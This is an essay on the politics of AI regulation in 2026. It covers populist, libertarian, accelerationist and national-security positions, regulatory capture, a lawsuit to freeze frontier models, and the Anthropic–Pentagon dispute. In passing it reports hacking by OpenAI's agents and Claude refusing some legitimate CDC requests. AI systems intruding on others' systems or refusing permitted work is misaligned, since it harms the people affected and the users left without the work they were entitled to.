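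The post is also an attempt to recruit people, so it stresses what the two movements share. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, which reports on a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction, suggests the partnership is lopsided. Sanders talked at length about human extinction when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The article calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

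Distrust of AI companies has spread among safety advocates too. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) says the movement has grown too close to the industry and that humanists should lead instead. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reproduces a statement accusing Anthropic of rushing to be first with self-improving AI, even though the company itself says such AI might escape human control and concentrate power. Someone worried about only one of these dangers could sign the statement, so the signatures don't show how many people fear both.

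### Josh Hawley and the populist right

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, supports many of the same policies for conservative reasons. In his book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021), he looks back to Theodore Roosevelt's battles with the trusts, and that year he introduced a bill to ban companies worth more than $100 billion from buying others. In 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed having an independent body license the most advanced AI models. In 2025 he worked with Blumenthal on a bill that would require federal tests of such models before release, and with another Democrat, Dick Durbin, on a bill that would let people sue AI developers over defective products.

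Hawley's reasons differ from AI Now's. He thinks self-government depends on ordinary people having work, families and independence. In 2025 he told a conference of national conservatives that AI was on course to benefit a rich elite at the expense of working people. He also accused the industry's leaders of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend human nature. A socialist could agree with him that Google is too powerful but reject nearly all his reasons for objecting to that power.

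One test of how deep this version of the fear goes is whether it would survive if a company took the right's side. In a comment on *Excerpts on AI*, a post about remarks by national conservatives, one reader predicted that most of the critics would be satisfied with a "MAGA AI". Another reasonably asked how many MAGA supporters this person had talked to about AI safety. Hawley was attacking Big Tech years before its leaders moved closer to Trump, and he continued afterwards. That suggests he objects to the companies' power and not just to their politics, but one senator's record is weak evidence of what millions of voters think.

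### When the companies are foreign

In Europe, fear of corporate dominance is also fear of dependence on another country. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider held 2%. A European government's dispute with an American AI company may therefore become a dispute with the US government.

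In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but many European officials saw the episode as a warning that a foreign president could potentially interrupt their work through a private supplier.

This fear can lead Europeans to support regulation or to oppose it. The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest platforms, most of them American. But in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, hoping to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. To people who worry that foreigners will own the technology, a rule that slows local competitors looks like a mistake. A few months later Mistral announced a partnership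 with Microsoft, so the lighter treatment had done little to keep it independent of large American companies.

### Two ways to respond

Americans who fear corporate dominance are similarly split. Some want the government to restrain the companies, while others think the companies will end up writing the rules.

Many people distrust both AI companies and the legislators who would regulate them. *California AI Compass* describes a survey of 1,400 Californians that Diffusion and three partners ran in spring 2025. Asked who would gain from AI, 59% chose corporations and the wealthiest households, and 20% chose working and middle-class people. Majorities of both Republicans (55%) and Democrats (64%) gave the first answer. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted strong laws, while 18% preferred to trust companies. Yet focus group participants doubted that legislators were independent. One worried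 that corporations with their money and lobbyists "will control whatever commission we set up".

Diffusion's partners included an advocacy group, and its report advises campaigners on which voters they can persuade, so its wording deserves some caution. Expecting the rich to gain most from AI is also a milder belief than expecting a few companies to dominate society. Still, the survey found both strong support for AI laws and deep suspicion of the people who would write them.

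People who want the state to act choose between several tools, and the tools rest on different ideas of what gives a company power:

- Antitrust assumes that the trouble is a lack of competitors.
- Liability assumes that companies do harm because others pay for it.
- Public ownership assumes that private owners will always put profit first.
- Sectoral bargaining, which the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes, lets workers negotiate with employers across a whole industry, so that a company can't undercut its rivals by using AI to lower conditions.
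- A halt to data centres attacks the physical supply of computing power, wherever the power of the companies comes from.

According to Gage, many AI Populists value a halt to construction mainly as leverage, because slowing construction would make a wider set of laws politically possible. Some in the camp think a halt is the wrong thing to fight for. A "token tax", apparently a charge on the small units of text that models process, is also meant as leverage, to get the laboratories to negotiate.

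Antitrust can conflict with the demands of people who fear AI takeover. With more competitors, more developers risk falling behind if they slow down. Amodei and others have called on companies to coordinate a slowdown in AI progress, but American antitrust law prohibits many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A government could solve this by requiring the slowdown or granting an exemption. People who fear AI companies more than AI itself may see an exemption as permission to form a cartel.

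### Regulatory capture

Some economists have long distrusted regulation. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors. A company with billions at stake has far more reason to follow the drafting of a rule than a citizen who would lose a few dollars. Regulators also need technical knowledge that the industry has, and they may hope to work there later.

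Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules can also attract sincere supporters. His example was laws in some American states that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians for doing so.

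In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that an agency should license the most powerful AI models. The following month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and his bootleggers were executives who would make more money if licensing protected them from startups and free software. Andreessen predicted that the bootleggers would get what they wanted, as he thought the largest American banks had from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. He wanted large companies and startups to be free to build AI as fast as they could, without government protection from rivals.

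Libertarians have since developed this charge. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, would leave the technology with an "unaccountable monopoly". He adds that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the knowledge and tools it needs to defend itself against AI. Petti points to *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known safety advocates. In the happier one, the US government forces the laboratories to merge under presidential control.

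An invented example shows how regulatory capture could work. Suppose audits cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on audits. A startup with revenue of $20 million spends all of it and closes. If the startup's closure is worth $50 million a year to the large company, that company makes a net gain of $30 million a year from the audit rule, so its managers have a reason to support the rule even if it makes nobody safer.

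If the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the startup survives, and the large company pays its $20 million and gains nothing from the rule. A capture theorist should then expect the large company to oppose the law. A small developer might still build something dangerous, but the exemption removes the advantage that Andreessen warned about.

### Replies to the capture argument

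Some critics go further than Yandle and say that AI companies invented or inflated the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence against this. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage the company.

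This evidence refutes the claim of a plot but not Yandle's argument, which assumed that the Baptists meant what they said. Motives can be mixed even inside one company. Alexander cites a New Yorker account in which an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed in 2017 that OpenAI join other laboratories in a coalition to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money.

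A second reply is that the industry spends heavily to stop regulation, which would be odd if it expected to profit from the rules. In 2024 Andreessen's firm, a16z, fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* calls a16z's campaign the most public and confrontational of all, though perhaps not the most influential. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that an industry fund with $100 million later singled out Alex Bores, who wrote a New York safety bill.

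Opposition from a16z fits Andreessen's theory that regulation helps big companies and hurts startups, because a16z invests in startups. The opposition of the largest developers is harder for him to explain. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although its cost threshold exempted nearly all of their small competitors. Anthropic, after winning amendments, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the most expensive models.

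Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that, to keep AI unregulated, industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that safety warnings serve the big laboratories. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings and deserve scepticism too.

Supporters of regulation also allege industry capture. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a federal draft that offered real safety gains in exchange for preempting many state laws. Prominent safety groups denounced it as industry capture. Opponents of regulation make the same charge against licensing laws, and either side could be right about a particular bill. The list of companies that support a bill is weak evidence of capture. It is more useful to find out which companies would pay for it, which it would exempt and who would enforce it.

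### The suit against five developers

In November 2026, four nonprofits bypassed the legislature and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs were the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, which has long campaigned against corporate influence in politics.

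The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers as well as competitors. It lets private plaintiffs who have lost money or property ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that such a diversion can give an organisation the right to sue under this law.

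Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence at all. A court order could in principle stop these practices before anyone is hurt, whereas compensation would come too late.

The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After setting out the companies'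 warnings, the complaint adds that they "are not wrong". Consumer advocates have thus turned the fear of AI takeover into a charge of corporate misconduct.

A state judge is unlikely to halt five of the world's largest AI developers based on forecasts. The plaintiffs probably have a stronger case when they cite harm that has already happened, such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But stopping intrusions like that would justify a narrower order than a freeze on all new models. Using executives' candid warnings against them in court also gives them a good reason to say less about the dangers next time.

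## Fear of government abuse of power

AI Now, Josh Hawley and the consumer groups suing AI developers would all give some public authority more power over AI. Many people distrust that authority at least as much as they distrust the companies, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

Some fear that the state will use AI to watch and coerce people, so they want laws that limit what police, soldiers and intelligence agencies may do with it. Others fear that officials will abuse the power to regulate AI, for example by refusing a licence to a company that has criticised the president. This second group wants fewer rules, or rules that leave officials little discretion.

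A person who fears the state might welcome the EU's AI Act, which restricts how police use live facial recognition in public places, although it exempts military and national security uses. The same person might dread China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require public chatbot services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

### AI as a tool of the state

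Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could read. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people, and still couldn't follow everyone. AI removes much of that limit, because software can transcribe calls, match faces and summarise a person's contacts very cheaply. Commercial brokers also sell American agencies bulk data that the agencies could not otherwise obtain. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to close this gap in the law.

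Governments have also needed large numbers of people to carry out coercion, and some of those people refuse. Brown's *Pentagon to Anthropic* quotes Dario Amodei's remark that human soldiers can disobey unconstitutional orders, a protection that fully autonomous weapons might remove. As with the fear of AI companies, the danger is greatest if AI always obeys its owner.

### Regulation as a tool of the state

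A company that needs an official's permission to release each product has good reason not to offend that official. Rules about what chatbots may write also affect what people can read. Brown cites a poll by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, in which 92% of Americans thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. That is easy to agree with, and a smaller majority, 60%, called it very or extremely important.

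In June 2026 the US government used its export powers to make Anthropic block access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the action rushed, opaque and legally dubious, partly because officials used export law to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The article also suggests that companies wanting a more predictable process may now accept required government approval for every new model.

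The episode supports the fear of government abuse, but the usual remedy of opposing new AI laws would not have prevented what happened. Officials used power they already had, and they could have done so even if Congress had passed no AI laws at all. Someone who wants to prevent such abuse may have to support a new law that limits officials' discretion.

### Dean Ball's exception

Dean Ball reaches a similar conclusion in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He calls himself both a classical liberal, roughly someone who wants a limited state and free markets, and a conservative who distrusts grand plans to remake the world, including libertarian ones. He regards the state as a "tragic necessity" that people must tolerate because civilisation can't do without it.

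Ball opposes almost all AI regulation. He rejects new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addictive design and pricing, as well as taxes or rules meant to protect jobs from AI. He opposes pauses and bans, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. He would repeal many older laws so that robots and self-driving cars could spread.

Ball makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, such as using advanced AI to attack hospitals and power plants or to develop biological weapons. Preventing mass death is good in itself, and national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state. Companies also have too little reason to prevent such disasters. Ball imagines that Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, releases a model that someone uses to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic could never pay for most of that damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care whether the damage is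 $1 trillion or $5 trillion.

Ball's fourth reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will get involved whatever libertarians want. Once security agencies understand that AI can be a weapon, they may try to keep the best systems for themselves and a few favoured partners. Ball calls this "the ultimate dystopia", because it would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of AI's benefits. He thinks libertarians who deny the risk of catastrophe will only delay the state's involvement a little. He would rather define the state's role narrowly now, with private institutions standing between the government and the laboratories.

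Ball's case therefore depends on a forecast of how institutions will behave. A narrow rule protects private development if it satisfies the security agencies, but it could bring about the monopoly he fears if it gives them staff, expertise and a legal foothold. Ball acknowledged this kind of risk in his 80,000 Hours interview, saying that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement and so creating the world people were trying to avoid. Private institutions could fail too, especially if the laboratories paid for their own inspections.

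### Surveillance as a remedy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered a far more intrusive answer to catastrophic risk. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to get, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven. Among billions of people, a few want to destroy a city.

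Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something forbidden, no authority can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. If one attacker could destroy a city, punishing them afterwards wouldn't help, so police would have to stop nearly every attempt.

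To show what this might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true or recommend introducing the tags now. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a despot, and that even preparing the system in advance is dangerous because somebody might switch it on.

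The proposal still alarms people because a sufficiently terrible danger could justify almost any amount of surveillance. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had already warned that better technology could help a totalitarian government last, and that exaggerating other catastrophic risks could lead people to accept one. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

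How much surveillance a ban on dangerous AI would need depends on the hardware required to build and run such AI. If building it takes a huge data centre, inspectors need to watch only the few organisations that own one. If anyone can run it on an ordinary computer, perhaps as an open-weight model whose trained parameters are free to download, inspectors may need to watch ordinary people. So a libertarian could support a ban today, when it would mean strict controls on the largest training runs, but oppose it later, when enforcing it would mean searching homes.

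### Adding tyranny to the threshold

The earlier rule was to support a law if p × f × L > C. To include the fear of the state, let q be the chance that the law itself brings about tyranny, and T the loss if it does. A voter then supports the law if:

p × f × L > C + q × T

As before, let L = 100, f = 0.2 and C = 1, so the threshold for p is 5% without any risk of tyranny. Suppose the voter thinks tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, so T = 100, and that the law has a 1% chance of causing it. The right-hand side rises from 1 to 2, and the threshold rises to 10%. A voter who puts the chance of catastrophe at 7% would support the law if they ignored the risk of tyranny, but oppose it if they counted that risk.

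Each additional percentage point of q raises the threshold by five points. At q = 5%, the voter needs to think catastrophe is more than 30% likely. Small differences in how much people distrust the state can therefore outweigh large differences in how much they fear AI. The threshold also depends on whether people could recover from tyranny. If the voter expects to vote the tyrant out within a few years and so sets T at 20, a q of 1% raises the threshold only from 5% to 6%.

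The value of q should be the change the law makes in the risk of tyranny. Suppose a voter who agrees with Ball expects a 3% chance of a tyrannical state monopoly on AI without any rule, and a 2% chance with a narrow rule. Then q is −1%, and the reduced risk of tyranny is enough to justify the rule, so the threshold for p falls to zero. A limit on government surveillance also has a negative q if it works, so someone who thinks AI catastrophe is impossible could still support it.

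### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In 2026 a dispute over a military contract tested both fears. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute's early months and sets out facts that neither side contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used its models.

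That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two prohibitions. It said that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

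On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. That act lets the government direct private production for national defense. Anthropic refused again on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on March 3.

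Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's behaviour was hard to reconcile with that fear. On March 4, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

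Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the Washington case, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) describes how it differs from the California case.

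| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation with an injunction | April 8: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect on September 25 | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

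Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But the Washington judges upheld the designation under the other law, so Anthropic remains barred from military contracts. As of November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

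### Who should decide lawful military use

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" and said the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The under secretary told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that account is right, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during a war.

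Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. The Washington majority also worried that restrictions inside the model might make it fail unexpectedly during an operation. That worry has some basis, because in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each model before use, but testing may not reveal every refusal.

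The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weak one for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude even in work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers abandoned that position in court, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

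Limiting the government to "lawful" uses also restricts it less than it seems to. Officials are the first to decide what the law allows, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to challenge them. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Lawfare points out that OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Hegseth can change Pentagon policy.

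### How critics of state power reacted

Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Brown objected to punishing a company for refusing to sell something, though she did not much mind the Pentagon ending the contract. She thought the threat to commandeer Anthropic's technology was even worse than the threat to blacklist the company. She called government officials the real enemy of civil liberties and said people should blame them before the companies that give in to them.

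Scott Alexander ranked the two threats the other way round in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before the supply chain designation. He said that using the Defense Production Act would be less bad because the government would have to coerce unwilling scientists openly and face the political consequences, which he saw as the system working as intended. A supply chain designation, he argued, would let officials ruin almost any American company they disliked. Alexander was fairly relaxed about autonomous weapons but thought Americans should have a chance to debate mass surveillance first. He also admitted that he defended Anthropic partly because he thought it took safety more seriously than its rivals.

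Ball called the threats incoherent because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as indispensable. After the designation, he called the affair a "death rattle of the old republic", according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. He also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

The Cato Institute backed Anthropic too, in a joint brief with FIRE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. But Cato argued in its commentary that Congress, not bureaucrats or the courts, should settle the underlying questions. Cato wanted clearer limits on how agencies use the data they hold, an end to bulk purchases from data brokers, reform of foreign intelligence surveillance, and warrants or similar approval for law enforcement's use of powerful technologies. None of these proposals would restrict the development of AI. Cato also thought an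 accountable human should be involved in any decision to kill, but it opposed a general ban on military AI.

An organisation that usually opposes regulation therefore asked for new AI-related laws without changing its view of the state. The laws it wanted would bind officials rather than companies, which are the target of most AI laws it opposes.

### Fearing both companies and the state

The dispute is difficult for people who fear both corporate dominance and government abuse of power, because each side presented itself as a check on the other. Anthropic refused to help the state spy on its citizens, and Hegseth said he was protecting an elected government from "the ideological whims of Big Tech".

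A person with both fears can support Anthropic's right to refuse and still think that neither its executives nor Hegseth should decide how much surveillance Americans live under. A law passed by Congress would address both fears better than a contract, because it would apply whichever company supplied the AI. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from finding other suppliers, and Lawfare reports that xAI quickly agreed to provide its model without restrictions. Companies that compete for government contracts may be a poor check on the government, even if their executives are sincere.

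The case is weaker evidence that these fears share a distrust of unchecked power. Briefs supporting Anthropic came from the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, retired military officers, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. Some of the filers were defending free speech, and others had a commercial interest in limiting the government's power over its suppliers. Many critics of the Pentagon also disliked the administration that ran it, and people's trust in government often depends on which party is in power.

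Ball's reaction is harder to explain as party loyalty, because he is a Republican who had worked in Trump's White House. A better test would describe the same dispute to supporters of both parties, varying the president's party and the company's politics. People who object to unchecked power itself should give the same answer in every version.

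## Faith in growth and fear of falling behind China

Many opponents of AI regulation would leave developers alone even under an honest and competent government, because they think rules delay the benefits of AI or help China take the lead. President Trump has given both reasons. He warned at a summit in November 2026 that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he resisted calls for a slowdown because China might gain an advantage.

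If China verifiably stopped building more capable AI tomorrow, the fear of falling behind would disappear, but faith in growth would be as strong a reason to oppose regulation as before.

### The cost of delay

The argument from growth begins with the hidden harm of regulation. The victims of a dangerous drug that officials approved know what happened to them, but people who die while officials delay a good drug never learn what would have saved them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962.

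Congress tightened drug approval rules because thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Few American families were affected, since Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had repeatedly refused to approve it. Delaying approval can therefore kill people or save them, depending on the product.

A rule that slows economic growth can become very costly over time. Suppose incomes grow by 3% a year without the rule and 2% with it. After fifty years, people are 39% poorer than they would have been without it. But if the rule stops growth for one year and growth then returns to 3%, they are only 3% poorer. Two people who value growth equally can therefore disagree about a pause because one expects a lasting slowdown and the other expects a single delay.

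A believer in growth sets C, the cost of the law, high in the threshold rule. In the earlier example, raising C from 1 to 10 raises the threshold from 5% to 50%, so such a person could think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and still consistently oppose the law.

Rules can also block improvements that nobody has thought of yet. When the US government stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000, hardly anyone foresaw ride-hailing apps. An official weighing costs and benefits can't count uses that no one has imagined, and so tends to undervalue freedom to experiment. This is a good point, but the official can't count unimagined harms either.

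### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned this reasoning into advice for governments in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The precautionary principle takes the opposite approach and requires inventors to show that their inventions are safe. Thierer objects that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never happen.

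Under his approach, courts would still punish fraud and injured people could still sue. His favourite precedent is American internet policy in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration let private companies lead and Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. American companies went on to dominate the internet, but they also had a huge home market and far more venture capital than their European rivals, so we can't tell from this precedent how much of their success came from light regulation.

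Thierer's plan to deal with problems as they appear has a weakness that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, so many depend on it that it is hard to change. Thierer stresses how little anyone knows at the start, while supporters of early regulation stress the difficulty of making changes later.

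Thierer makes an exception for harm that would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. People who fear AI takeover say it would be irreversible and catastrophic, so they mostly disagree with him about how likely it is and how soon it could happen. Dean Ball makes a similar exception for catastrophic misuse. New evidence could lead people like Thierer and Ball to support a particular law without changing their general view of regulation.

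### When progress becomes a duty

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible with few legal limits. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in 2022 in a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, and its name plays on effective altruism. One of its founders, known online as Beff Jezos, turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

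The founders base their argument on physics. The universe tends towards greater entropy, or roughly, energy spreads out, and living things speed this up by using energy. A civilisation that spreads through space and uses ever more energy speeds it up on a vast scale. Since AI would help civilisation grow, they conclude that building it serves the universe's purpose.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because how the universe tends to develop doesn't determine what people ought to do. Human bodies tend to decay, but that doesn't mean doctors should stop treating patients. And if physics made the outcome certain, there would be no need to campaign against regulation.

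Accelerationists have a better argument about safety. Many expect that numerous competing AI systems would keep one another in check more reliably than a regulator could. Like AI Now, they object to a few organisations controlling the technology, but they want more developers and fewer rules. Whether competition would work depends on whether AI makes attack easier than defence. If one AI system could design a deadly virus faster than a thousand others could design and distribute a vaccine, having more systems would increase the danger.

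Marc Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile and in October 2023 published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemies, which he said were ideas and not people, included existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle.

Andreessen also cited research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and that nearly all the rest goes to the public. If that held for AI, much of the loss from slowing the companies down would fall on everyone else. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across American business over half a century. It doesn't show how much a few dominant AI companies would keep, and it doesn't account for the damage they might do.

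By calling delay murder, Andreessen goes much further than Thierer, who wants a presumption in favour of innovation that evidence can overturn. Andreessen counts the main reason for delaying frontier AI among the enemy ideas. Yet if preventable deaths are what matter, then the deaths that a reckless release might cause matter too. Whatever he calls delay, his argument still requires the chance of catastrophe to be very small.

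Nick Bostrom followed the same reasoning to the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He accepted that delaying technology would be an enormous loss, because trillions of people could eventually live in space. But the future could last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a small fraction of it, while extinction would waste nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His conclusion depends on giving full weight to people who don't exist yet. Someone who cares only about people alive now, about 60 million of whom die each year, has a much stronger reason to hurry.

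Accelerationists can reject the same law for different reasons. Some set C very high, and others think p is close to zero. A few would not greatly mind if intelligent machines replaced humanity, so L looks small to them. If researchers proved that the danger was real, only those who think p is close to zero would have to reconsider.

Not everyone who dislikes a slowdown expects AI to go well. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) called this sudden consensus "nonrational", but he also predicted that AI would enable the next 9/11 and might bring about the next financial crisis, pandemic or world war.

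### The China argument

Andreessen had already made the second argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. It needs five premises:

- The country that leads in AI will gain lasting military and economic power.
- China is close enough behind to overtake the United States.
- Regulation would slow American developers enough to matter.
- China would not slow down in return.
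- A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers that regulation would prevent.

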